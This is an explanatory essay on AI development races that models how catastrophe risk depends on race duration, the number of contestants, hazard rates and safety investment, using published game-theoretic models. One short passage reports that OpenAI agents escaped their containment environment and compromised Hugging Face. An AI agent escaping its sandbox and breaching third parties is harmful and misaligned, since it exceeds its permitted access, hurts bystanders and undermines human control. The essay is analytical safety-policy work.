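# Race duration and cumulative hazard in AI development races

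## Why the length of a race might matter

In an AI race, several companies or states each try to build the most advanced artificial intelligence before their rivals do. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are racing now, with the United States and China competing behind them. Many people who build or study AI fear that it could end in catastrophe, by which they usually mean that humans permanently lose control of it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses this danger alongside two that arms races have always carried: falling behind a rival and starting a war. People who agree about most of this still disagree about whether the danger also depends on how long the race lasts.

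Some people argue that a long race is dangerous because every contestant is training and running systems that nobody fully controls, so each additional month is another chance for something to go badly wrong. They conclude that it would be better to finish the race quickly or for everyone to stop. Others argue that a fast race is dangerous because people in a hurry cut corners. Rendall and colleagues worry about a race to the bottom on safety practices, and some people in the race share that worry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a blog post that no lab had solved alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios quoted the post in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

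These two people may be making different assumptions about whose system can cause the catastrophe, and may not disagree about speed at all. Accidents can accumulate over a long race only if the contestants' systems can cause one before the race ends. If only the winner's system can cause one, no risk accumulates during the race, and what matters is how carefully the winner built it. Corner-cutting is a problem under either assumption, so the worry about long races needs an extra premise that the worry about fast races does not.

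### Adding up the danger

A contestant is a company or state trying to build the most advanced AI before its rivals. Race duration is the time from the start of the dangerous stretch of development until one contestant finishes or all of them stop. The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) takes this way of measuring risk from models of environmental disaster.

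Write λ(t) for the hazard rate at time t and T for the race duration. The cumulative hazard H is the hazard rate added up over the race:

H = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt

Over a very short interval dt, the chance of getting through unharmed is 1 − λ(t)dt. Multiplying these chances together for the whole race gives a survival probability of e^(−H), so the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

Gan's example is a hazard of 1 percent a month lasting for a year. The cumulative hazard is H = 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen only once, so it can happen in the twelfth month only if it didn't happen in the first eleven.

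P is nearly equal to H when H is small, but well below it when H is large. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Adding 0.12 to H then raises the probability by only about 3 points, because in three cases out of four the catastrophe has already happened.

A hazard of 4 percent a month for three months also gives 0.12, so a contestant who finishes in a quarter of the time at four times the hazard rate has the same cumulative hazard. H depends on both T, the concern with long races, and λ, the concern with fast ones. Anyone arguing that a shorter race is safer therefore has to say how hurrying affects the hazard rate. Hurrying could raise it by drawing resources away from safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, for instance, analyses firms that split scarce resources between speed and safety.

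### Whose system can cause the catastrophe

Formal models of AI races make one of three assumptions about who adds hazard, and they do not always advertise which.

Winner-only risk is the assumption that only the winner's system can cause the catastrophe. Under this assumption, two reckless labs do no harm if a careful one beats them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) states this assumption in a footnote. Its model does not include time, and the danger comes from the precautions the winner skipped.

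Frontier risk is the assumption that the hazard depends only on the most advanced system in existence. A lab that trails the leader adds no hazard of its own, however small the gap. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes this assumption. In its model, disaster occurs when the leader's technology crosses an unknown threshold. The rival matters because it gives the leader a reason to keep going.

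Every-contestant risk is the assumption that each contestant's work adds to a hazard that all of them bear. For example, a system that escapes from the lab in last place can also ruin the lab in first place. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adopts this assumption, with a catastrophe that starts at any lab destroying what every lab stood to gain.

Who causes a catastrophe and who suffers from it are easily confused. Everybody suffers in all of these models. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, for example, an AI disaster is worth zero to every team, including the winner. The remark that "we are all at risk" is therefore true under each assumption and can't help determine whether the length of a race matters.

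In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the environment meant to contain them and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios reported that OpenAI then paused parts of its development work. Nobody had won any race at that point, and the harm fell on a bystander. The incident fits poorly with the assumption of winner-only risk, at least if that assumption is meant to cover accidents of every size.

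A defender of winner-only risk could reasonably reply that the breach was nowhere near a catastrophe. Perhaps only a system far more capable than today's could do something irreversible, and perhaps the first contestant to build one wins the race by doing so. If so, catastrophe becomes possible only when the race is won, and there is no dangerous period before then.

The length of a race seems to matter mainly if catastrophe becomes possible some way before the finish, because hazard can then accumulate over the remaining stretch of development. How many contestants add to that hazard depends partly on how close together they are. A leader far ahead may go through the stretch alone, in which case "frontier risk" is a fair description. If three labs are within a few months of one another, all three may be in it at once, and it takes a further argument to show that the two behind are harmless.

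### Danger by the month and danger by the step

A longer race is not necessarily worse, even if every contestant can cause a catastrophe, because the danger may come with progress rather than with time.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), although the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* notes that the distinction appeared in a few earlier places, including a 2013 piece by Nick Beckstead. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition. The standard example is an asteroid: without any means of deflecting one, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is another year in which it could happen. A step risk comes from passing into a new condition, and in general it does not depend on how long the transition takes or how long one waits before starting. Waiting in itself therefore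 adds to the danger from a state risk, while with a step risk, delay helps or hurts depending on what people do with the time.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, offers a medical comparison. A patient with heart disease has a small risk of dying on any given day, and that risk accumulates. Bypass surgery carries a much larger risk, but the patient faces it only once. Delaying the operation for a year adds a year of the daily risk without changing the risk of the operation, unless a better surgeon becomes available in the meantime.

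In that comparison, as in the 2014 book, the state is the world without superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and the step is building it. McAleese (2022) uses the terms the same way in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* McAleese guesses that a year's delay would lower the risk from AI by about one percentage point by allowing more safety research, and calculates that it would raise the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes by only 0.0001 of a point. Nuclear war and new weapons would add more, but none of these added risks comes from the race. If AI is purely a step risk, a three-year race and a ten-year race are equally dangerous, other things being equal.

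Other things include the systems that the contestants already have. Gan moves the distinction inside AI development, and that changes what it implies. State hazard becomes the danger that accrues for each month spent with systems of a given capability: a model in use can act against its developers' intentions, and the longer they use it the more chances it has. Step hazard becomes the danger that accrues for each gain in capability, however long the gain takes, because every stronger model has properties that nobody yet knows. Let F stand for capability, rising from 0 at the start of the dangerous stretch to 1 at the end. Leaving safety research aside for the moment, the cumulative hazard is then

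H = ∫₀ᵀ h(F(t)) dt + ∫₀¹ k(F) dF

where h is the state hazard per month at a given capability and k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. The race duration T appears in the first integral and is absent from the second.

If half of the 0.12 in the earlier example is state hazard and half is step hazard, H depends on how long the same climb in capability takes. Over two years, the state hazard doubles to 0.12 and the step hazard stays at 0.06, so H rises to 0.18, a probability of about 16 percent. Over six months, H falls to 0.09, or about 9 percent. If the whole 0.12 were step hazard, the schedule would make no difference.

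That arithmetic holds the danger of each system fixed, an assumption that people worried about fast races will dispute. Safety research also takes time. In Gan's model, it builds up a stock of knowledge that reduces both kinds of hazard at every later level of capability, so a slower race means more months of exposure but better preparation at each level. In the example, the two-year race is safer than the one-year race only if the additional safety work cuts its cumulative hazard by more than a third. Much of the disagreement over race duration is probably about how much protection a month of safety research provides, which, as Gan points out, nobody has measured.

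### What would make the hazard stop

People who fear a long race tend to recommend ending it quickly, either by letting someone win or by getting everyone to stop. Both remedies work only if the hazard ends when the race does.

A race has a decisive finish if neither the winner nor the losers add hazard afterwards. The winner's system has to remain safe permanently, because losing control of it would be the worst way for the race to end. The losers, whose systems may have been almost as dangerous as the winner's just before the finish, have to stop advancing their systems and stop running any that are dangerous. They might give up, the winner might force them to stop, or the winner's AI might protect everyone against theirs. McAleese expects a well-aligned superintelligence to be powerful enough to remove all further risks. In Gan's racing model, the danger ends at completion by assumption,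 for example because an AI that outperforms the best human experts, and is still under control, helps to align its successors.

Analysts disagree about whether the winner of an AI race could gain a lasting lead. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, in the *Situational Awareness* chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), expects superintelligence to confer a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the race has no finish line. It notes that the race to the Moon ended with a landing, whereas weapons technology has historically spread fast to any state with the means to build it, and software is easier to copy than weapons. Rendall and colleagues report a similar split among scholars of international relations, some of whom think that espionage would soon wipe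 out any lead. If the sceptics are right, a contestant who rushes ahead gains a lead of only a few months, and the hazard continues with more capable systems than before.

A universal pause is a halt to capability work that binds every contestant. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would favour a pause if every competitor joined in. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In a partial pause, some contestants halt while others continue. One example was OpenAI's suspension of its own training after the Hugging Face breach, which Sam Altman described in remarks that Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

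If everyone stops, step hazard stops until work resumes, but state hazard continues because the existing systems are still there. Two models by the economists Fudenberg and Koh show how the effect of a pause depends on the source of the hazard. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that hazard comes only from developing the technology, not from using it, so stopping ends the danger at once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), hazard depends on how far the most advanced system exceeds a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions and rises at a steady pace. A system above the threshold keeps generating hazard during a pause until the threshold catches up.

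If the leader pauses at a distance D above the threshold and the threshold rises at speed g, the threshold takes D/g to catch up. For example, if the leader is six months of full-speed work ahead and safety advances at half that speed, the pause must last twelve months. At a constant hazard of 1 percent a month, those twelve months add 0.12 to the cumulative hazard, giving the same 11 percent risk as a year of racing at that rate. A universal pause would immediately stop hazard from accumulating only if it also covered the use of existing systems, by withdrawing the dangerous ones or restricting what they can do. The pauses people usually discuss cover only the building of new systems.

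Whether a shorter race is safer therefore depends on who adds hazard during the race (no one until there is a winner, only the leader, or every contestant), whether the hazard accrues with time or with progress, and what, if anything, ends it.

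## Models in which only the winner's system is dangerous

When only the winner's system is dangerous, speed is dangerous only because people who fear losing take fewer precautions. Economists and AI researchers have built several models on this idea or a similar one. In some, the length of the race doesn't affect the risk, and in others, extra time makes the outcome safer.

### Capability minus safety

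Armstrong and colleagues wrote the best-known of these models at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute in 2013, and a journal published it in 2016. In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Subtracting s is a crude way to represent how precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

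Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. If μ is large, capability decides most races, and a team gains little by skimping on precautions. If μ is close to 0, a little skimping decides the race, and in equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the same model, suggests that firms might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because being first may not be worth much, or because a disaster may threaten the wider economy, which they also care about.

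Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows any team's capability, including its own. This is somewhat realistic, because AI developers know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is or which approach will work. If both teams take full precautions, each wins half the time, nothing goes wrong, and each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If either team cuts its safety to 0.9 while the other stays at 1, it wins 59.5 percent of the time and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54, so both have an incentive to cut safety.

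The teams stop cutting safety when both are at 0.5. A team that dropped to 0.4 would again win 59.5 percent of the time, but its payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.24. Rising to 0.6 would also give it 0.24. Neither team can gain by changing its safety level alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Half of these races end in disaster, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would be if both were careful.

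The general formula comes from the same balancing. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is the extra disaster risk ε multiplied by 1/n, the chance that the team would have won anyway. Setting gain equal to cost gives

s = μ/(en)

or total safety if that comes to more than 1.

If each team knows its own capability x but not the other teams', the equilibrium becomes s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), with the same ceiling. Weaker teams take more risks than stronger ones, and the strongest team always wins.

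If all teams have full information, the outcome depends on the leader's margin Δ over the second team. The second team can overtake only by going more than Δ below the leader's safety level s. That would give it a payoff of about s − Δ, whereas letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e). It therefore does not try to overtake as long as s is no greater than Δ/e, and the leader sets s to Δ/e. With full enmity, a leader that is 0.2 ahead builds an AI with an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster.

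With μ = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case. Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Adding teams raises the risk in these cases, but can lower it when teams know only their own capability and μ is large. At μ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 2.1 percent to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams take risks and five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

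None of these formulas includes a date or duration, so Fudenberg and Koh call the model a static race. If the winner's safety level is 0.5, the probability of disaster is 50 percent whether the race lasts one year or ten. If the teams instead faced a hazard rate of 1 percent a month, the risk would be 11 percent over one year and 70 percent over ten.

In the paper's conclusion, Armstrong and colleagues remark that if a race takes a while, each team trims its precautions slightly in response to the others until they all reach the equilibrium. A very short race might then be safer than a long one, because it could end before they reached it. The extra danger of a long race would come from teams reducing their precautions further, with no accident risk accumulating along the way.

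### Speed against safety

In that model, each team picks a single number for how much it skimps on safety. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda of the University of Chicago and Mattias Polborn of Vanderbilt University treat skimping as a budget decision in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of getting there first but leaves less for safety, while spending on safety lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival.

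AGI has an arrival date in this model, but the risk analysed is the probability of doom given that AGI arrives. That probability depends on how firms divided their resources, and a longer race does not by itself increase it.

If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that the race becomes riskier as more firms try to outpace one another. More competitors don't always behave more recklessly, however. In an earlier model by Polborn alone (2025), a second competitor creates the danger, and further ones reduce the recklessness.

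There is also a critical market size above which the firms' expected payoff from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet they still race. According to Dziuda, this is because a firm that drops out will suffer from a catastrophe just as much as one that stays in, so it may as well take part and hope to win. UChicago Harris says this could help explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology and call for regulation while spending billions on it.

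When every firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the same cutoff in the number of firms. More resources raise the risk on arrival when the market is above the cutoff, but can lower it when the market is below, because each firm can put more into safety as well as capabilities. The difference probably arises in part because firms in the smaller market expect to gain from AGI, and so have something to lose if it goes wrong.

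Therefore, breaking up the industry and giving more resources to a handful of firms would both hasten AGI, but the first would make it more dangerous, while the second might make it safer. One cannot tell from the length of a race alone which of these happened. Restricting computing power would delay AGI, but in a concentrated market it might also make AGI more dangerous when it arrived. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain.

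### Waiting to understand the technology

A contestant who could already deploy a dangerous technology may have reason to wait, because it will understand the technology better later. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this choice. Two states compete for a decisive strategic advantage. Each starts with a level of knowledge about the technology from 1 to 3 and has a fixed chance of moving up a level in every period. Each also decides in every period whether to use the technology against its rival and, if so, how powerful a version to use, up to its own level of knowledge.

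A state that uses the most powerful version it can build takes the largest risk of disaster. Using a version one level below its knowledge reduces the risk. At level 3, the state has mastered the technology and cannot cause a disaster.

In one of their numerical cases, a state at level 1 that waits until level 2 to use a technology of the same power reduces its risk from 11 percent to 1 percent. The chance of moving up in this case is 1 percent per period, so the wait lasts a hundred periods on average. In another of their cases the chance is 25 percent, which would shorten the average wait to four periods. The state's risk on deployment would be 1 percent after either wait, because periods in which nobody deploys add no risk.

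In this model, an attempt by either state can cause a disaster that harms both. The risk therefore does not come strictly from the winner, since the state that is behind can also cause the disaster. The state with the more powerful version goes first, and if its attempt is inconclusive, the other gets a turn. If that is inconclusive too, both can try again in the next period. Danger can therefore build up with each attempt rather than with each month. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of disaster and a 50 percent chance of being inconclusive, a state that keeps trying until it gets a conclusive result has a 20 percent chance of ending in disaster.

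A disaster costs each state 1, while losing the race costs e, which is again enmity and is always less than 1. Greater enmity never lowers the overall risk in this model and often raises it, because a state with more to lose from defeat is less willing to wait.

The contestant in second place is sometimes the most impatient to deploy. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is behind, but not hopelessly so, and can win only by taking a short cut. If enmity is high and the laggard's cruder technology has a decent chance of working, the laggard deploys immediately, at the limit of what it understands. The leader may then deploy early as well, partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard catches up, it can use an equally powerful version that it understands better, and the risk falls. If enmity is moderate or the laggard's position is hopeless, the laggard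 instead waits until it has caught up, so a close race is more dangerous.

Waiting also explains how a safer technology can lead to more disasters. In one example, with one state ahead and enmity at 0.3, both states use the most powerful version they have whenever its risk is below about 17 percent. When the risk is above about 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which both hold off, and if the laggard catches up, they use only the weaker version. With these numbers, the model implies that reducing the risk of the most powerful version from 21 percent to 16 raises the overall probability of disaster from about 4 percent to about 17, because the states no longer think it worth waiting.

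### Deploying early when everyone shares the loss

One might expect contestants to wait if the catastrophe were terrible enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025 and since revised, argues that they wouldn't. Two states are racing to deploy AGI, and the game ends when one of them does. Only this first deployment carries any risk. AGI is worth V, and deploying it costs the leader I. With probability π it is aligned, and with probability 1 − π it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. If S is the share of the prize that goes to the follower, the payoffs are

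Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term, −(1 − π)D, is the same in the leader's and the follower's payoffs, so it cancels when a state compares them to decide which role to take. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), which does not depend on D, the size of the catastrophe.

For example, let V = 30, I = 10, D = 100 and π = 0.8, and suppose the follower gets no benefit. The leader expects 24 − 20 − 10 = −6 and the follower expects −20. Both states would get zero if nobody deployed, but each would rather lose 6 than 20, so each tries to go first. The firms in Dziuda's model race despite a negative expected value for much the same reason.

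In this example, a state prefers leading to following once V passes 12.5, but deployment itself has positive value for the state only when V passes 37.5. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". The region widens as the catastrophe gets worse. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the first threshold would still be 12.5, but the second would rise to 262.5. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) applies these payoffs to a race with any number of participants.

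If a state believes that its own safety work is better than its rival's, the catastrophe no longer cancels out. It pushes the state to deploy sooner, because letting the rival go first seems more dangerous. If a state in the example thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being aligned and its rival's has a 70 percent chance, this belief alone lowers the first threshold from 12.5 to zero. Tan cites the heads of several AI companies who have justified their part in the race on similar grounds.

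Tan's remedies change the payoffs. Someone who counted both states' losses would want deployment only if V exceeded 62.5. Either a penalty of 2D on unsafe deployment, paid only by the leader, or a guarantee of 40 percent of the prize for the follower would raise the leader's threshold to this level. Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral worth twice the loss from global ruin, and sees smaller penalties as a partial deterrent.

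Whether the cancellation effect applies depends on what a state expects to happen if it holds back. Tan compares going first with letting the rival go first at the same moment and with the same π. If holding back would instead delay the whole race, the catastrophe would not cancel, because the eventual deployment would be safer. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, arguing that the race is already under way. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose before the race begins and mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first.

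The clock comes in through π. After τ years of safety research, the probability that AGI is aligned is

π = 1 − e^(−aτ)

where a is the rate of learning (Tan writes λ, the letter already in use here for the hazard rate). The chance of catastrophe is therefore e^(−aτ). With a at 0.5 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, it is 61 percent after one year and 8 percent after five. Nothing in the model can go wrong before deployment, so a state that waits gives up a chance at the prize but takes no accident risk by waiting.

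In Tan's model, the probability of catastrophe falls from one toward zero as the race gets longer, the reverse of the constant-hazard result, 1 − e^(−λT), which rises from zero toward one. Fear of either long or short races could therefore be supported by a single exponential curve, given the assumptions of the corresponding model.

### How far the winner-only assumption holds

Armstrong and colleagues defend the assumption in the footnote that states it. They say that if another team's AI causes a disaster first, that team has "won" by building the first AI. This makes the assumption true more or less by definition, but the winner is now whoever first builds an AI that can cause a disaster, which may happen long before anyone has an AI that ends the competition. The footnote rules out two disasters in one race, but not a long dangerous period.

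A more substantial defence is that the first system ends the contest. Armstrong and colleagues assume that it will be powerful and transformative. Tan goes further, expecting the first state with AGI to dominate the second militarily, politically and economically, leaving it with approximately nothing. If so, the losers' systems have no opportunity to do harm. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay, builds the same idea into its payoffs. They include a chance that the winning side loses control of its AI, but if that AI is aligned, the loser is dominated.

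The assumption is also easier to defend if weaker systems can't do comparable damage. Stafford and colleagues open with the example of the physicist Edward Teller, who realised in 1942 that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations turned out to be flawed, but some physicists went on worrying until the Trinity test of 1945. Only a working bomb could have done this, so a project two years from having one posed no such danger, and a longer project would have given people more time to check the calculations. Tan similarly claims that narrow AI systems, built for specific tasks, are much less likely to escape their guardrails than AGI, which would be better at getting around them.

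But Tan counts large language models among the narrow systems, which were supposed to be bad at escaping, and the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face breach ran on language models.

Stafford and colleagues also mention accidents that their model would exclude. Pathogens escaped from Soviet biological weapons laboratories several times, and criminals stole cyberweapons that the United States government had developed. The pathogens escaped without any state using them as weapons. If AI development resembles work on pathogens more than work on the first atomic bomb, accidents can happen even while developers hold off on deployment.

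The assumption that only the winner's system is dangerous is harder to defend when rivals are close behind. In AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the leading company has two competitors only one month behind it. If the leader has just built the first system that could cause a catastrophe, the competitors' systems will remain too weak to cause one for about a month. After that, the assumption holds only if the winner can stop its competitors from catching up. Leonard Dung and a co-author argue in *Against racing to AGI* that advocates of racing overestimate what the winner would gain. A winner with only a modest advantage might not be able to stop them.

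Even a small departure from the assumption can reverse the effect of a long race. Suppose that learning proceeds as in the example from Tan's model, but that the contestants' work also creates a hazard of 1 percent a month before anyone deploys. To come through unharmed, the world has to survive the race and then the winner's deployment, so

P = 1 − e^(−λT)(1 − e^(−aT))

With λ = 0.12 a year and a = 0.5 a year, the probability of catastrophe is:

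| Race duration | Only the winner's deployment is dangerous | Racing also adds 1 percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 61% | 65% |
| 3 years | 22% | 46% |
| 5 years | 8% | 50% |
| 10 years | 1% | 70% |

In the middle column, a longer race is always safer. In the right-hand column, the safest race lasts ln(1 + a/λ)/a years, or a little over three years. In longer races, the contestants eventually add danger faster than they learn to avoid it.

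## Adding up risk when every contestant contributes

The 1 percent a month in the last example was a single figure for the whole race. If every contestant's systems can cause a catastrophe, that figure is the sum of the contestants' monthly risks, and it changes whenever a contestant joins, leaves or speeds up. How such a change affects the total risk over the race depends on what ends the race.

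### A race of fixed length

Suppose that N contestants race for exactly T months and that each of them adds a hazard of h a month. The cumulative hazard is

H = N × h × T

and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), as before. Nobody has measured h for any AI lab, so the figures here only illustrate the sum. Three labs at 0.5 percent a month for 24 months give H = 3 × 0.005 × 24 = 0.36, a probability of 30 percent.

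If the labs finish in 12 months instead, H halves and the probability falls to about 16.5 percent. But if cutting corners to finish that soon triples the monthly hazard, H rises to 0.54 and the probability to 42 percent.

If one lab leaves and the other two still finish in 24 months, the risk is 21 percent. But the race may take longer without the third lab, and if it takes 40 months, the risk is 33 percent, higher than if the lab had stayed. The break-even point is 36 months, because two labs racing for 36 months and three labs racing for 24 both add up to 72 lab-months.

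It also matters which lab leaves. Suppose the same total of 1.5 percent a month comes from two careful labs at 0.2 percent each and a careless one at 1.1 percent. If the careless lab left, the risk over 24 months would fall from 30 percent to 9 percent, but if a careful lab left instead, it would fall only to 27 percent.

Adding the hazards this way assumes that accidents at different labs are independent. If all three labs rely on the same safety technique and it fails at all of them at once, three labs are no more dangerous than one, and the risk over 24 months is 11 percent. Real labs probably fall between these two cases, since they build similar systems by similar methods.

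### A race that ends when someone succeeds

The race ends when one contestant succeeds, not on a date agreed in advance. Economists have a standard way to represent this, developed for firms competing for a patent. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury 1979), each of several identical firms makes an investment that gives it a random completion date, and the firm with the earliest date wins the prize. The dates follow an exponential distribution, so a firm that has not yet succeeded has the same chance of succeeding in the next month however long it has been trying. This chance is the success rate, s (in the previous section, s was a safety level).

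If the firms' success dates are independent, their success rates add. With N firms at rate s each, the first success arrives at rate Ns, so the race lasts 1/(Ns) on average. Each firm's chance of winning is its share of the total rate.

Nothing can go wrong in Loury's race, but it is easy to add accidents, because an accident is simply another event that might arrive first. Write Σs for the contestants' total success rate and Σh for their total accident rate. The probability that neither event has happened by time t is e^(−(Σh + Σs)t), and the chance of an accident in the next instant dt is then Σh dt. Adding this up over all possible times gives

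P = ∫₀^∞ Σh e^(−(Σh + Σs)t) dt = Σh / (Σh + Σs)

At any moment, the odds that the next event will be an accident rather than a success are Σh to Σs. These odds never change, so they are also the odds for the whole race.

Three labs match the earlier example if each has an accident rate of 0.5 percent a month and a success rate of 1/72 a month. The race would last 24 months on average if accidents could not interrupt it. The probability that an accident comes first is 0.015/(0.015 + 0.0417), or 26 percent, compared with 30 percent when the race lasted exactly 24 months. The probability is lower because a race that ends a year early avoids more risk than a race that runs a year late adds.

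Now suppose that there are six labs instead of three. The total accident rate doubles, but so does the total success rate. The race lasts 12 months on average and the risk is still 26 percent. A single lab would take 72 months on average and would also face a risk of 26 percent. With N identical contestants, N cancels:

P = Nh / (Nh + Ns) = h / (h + s)

Doubling the number of labs would double the hazard in each month but halve the length of the race, so the cumulative hazard would stay the same.

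The risk therefore depends on the hazard per unit of progress, h/s, which is 0.36 for each lab in the example. A new contestant raises the risk only if its ratio is higher than that of the existing contestants. A fourth lab with the same success rate as the others but an accident rate of only 0.1 percent a month would lower the risk from 26 to 22 percent, even though it would add to the total hazard. A fourth lab with the same monthly accident rate as the others but a seventh of their success rate would raise the risk to 31 percent.

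The same reasoning applies when a lab leaves the race. Suppose the two careful labs and the careless one all have the same success rate. If a careful lab leaves, the risk rises from 26 percent to 32 percent, because the race lasts longer and the careless lab has more time to cause an accident. In the race of fixed length, the same departure lowered the risk. If the careless lab leaves, the risk falls to 13 percent. A careful lab that is thinking of quitting for safety reasons therefore needs to estimate how much longer the race would last without it.

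Contestants may also change their behaviour when others join. Loury found that each firm invests less as the number of firms rises, although the first success still comes earlier. If a contestant's accident rate falls in proportion to its success rate, the total risk stays the same. But part of the accident rate may come from systems the contestant has already deployed, and that part won't fall when the contestant invests less in research. In that case, h/s rises and the crowded race is more dangerous.

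### When extra contestants do add risk

The result that the number of contestants doesn't matter depends on strong assumptions, one of which is that contestants don't build on their own work. As Doraszelski (2003) points out, the exponential distribution makes firms' knowledge from past research irrelevant to their current efforts. In such a model, a lab that has been working for five years is no more likely to finish next month than an identical lab that started yesterday. This seems wrong for AI, where each generation of models builds on the one before.

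Economists have tried to fix this by dividing the race into stages. Suppose each lab has to complete two stages in order, each stage takes 36 months on average, and the accident rate is still 0.5 percent a month. Let q be the probability that a lab working alone completes a stage before it has an accident, which is about 0.85 here. A single lab survives both stages with probability q², so the risk of an accident is 28 percent.

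With two labs, the probability that one of them completes its first stage before either has an accident is also q. The next success is then equally likely to come from the leader, which ends the race, or from the laggard, which only draws level. In that case, the world has to get through another period of danger before anyone finishes. The probability of survival is therefore q²(1 + q)/2, and the risk is 34 percent. With three labs, it is 38 percent. The additional risk comes from duplicated work, because the losing labs create hazard by completing stages that turn out not to bring the finish closer.

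Accumulated knowledge can also reduce the number of contestants. In a model from *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a firm's chance of making the discovery depends on how long it has spent on research. If two firms would both lose money by staying in until one succeeded, the slightest head start keeps the follower out, and only the leader adds hazard. In the AI race, several contestants remain close behind the leader, presumably because they think the prize is worth the expense.

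Another assumption is that the first success stops every lab. Suppose instead that each lab continues until it succeeds, and that its accidents count until then. In the example without stages, each lab has a 74 percent chance of finishing safely, so the chance that all three do is 0.74³, or about 40 percent, and the risk is about 60 percent. Gan's calibrated model also counts the hazard along every lab's path, including the paths of labs that arrive late. This is probably part of why more labs mean more risk in that model, at least when each lab's hazard doesn't depend on how many others there are.

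Under frontier risk, by contrast, extra contestants make the race safer if they don't change how dangerous the leading system is. They shorten the race without adding any hazard of their own. The table compares these cases for labs each with an accident rate of 0.5 percent a month. In every case except the race of fixed length, a lab working alone would take 72 months on average to finish.

| Who adds hazard, and until when | 1 lab | 2 labs | 3 labs |
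|---|---|---|---|
| Every lab, for exactly 24 months | 11% | 21% | 30% |
| Every lab, until the first success | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Every lab, until one completes two stages | 28% | 34% | 38% |
| Every lab, until it succeeds itself | 26% | 46% | 60% |
| Only the leading lab, until the first success | 26% | 15% | 11% |

People could therefore agree that three labs are racing, and agree on how dangerous each one is, but disagree about whether a fourth would make things worse.

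### The safest speed

In these examples, a lab's success rate and accident rate are separate numbers. In practice, a lab that speeds up changes both. Let a contestant's accident rate be

h = a + bs + cs²

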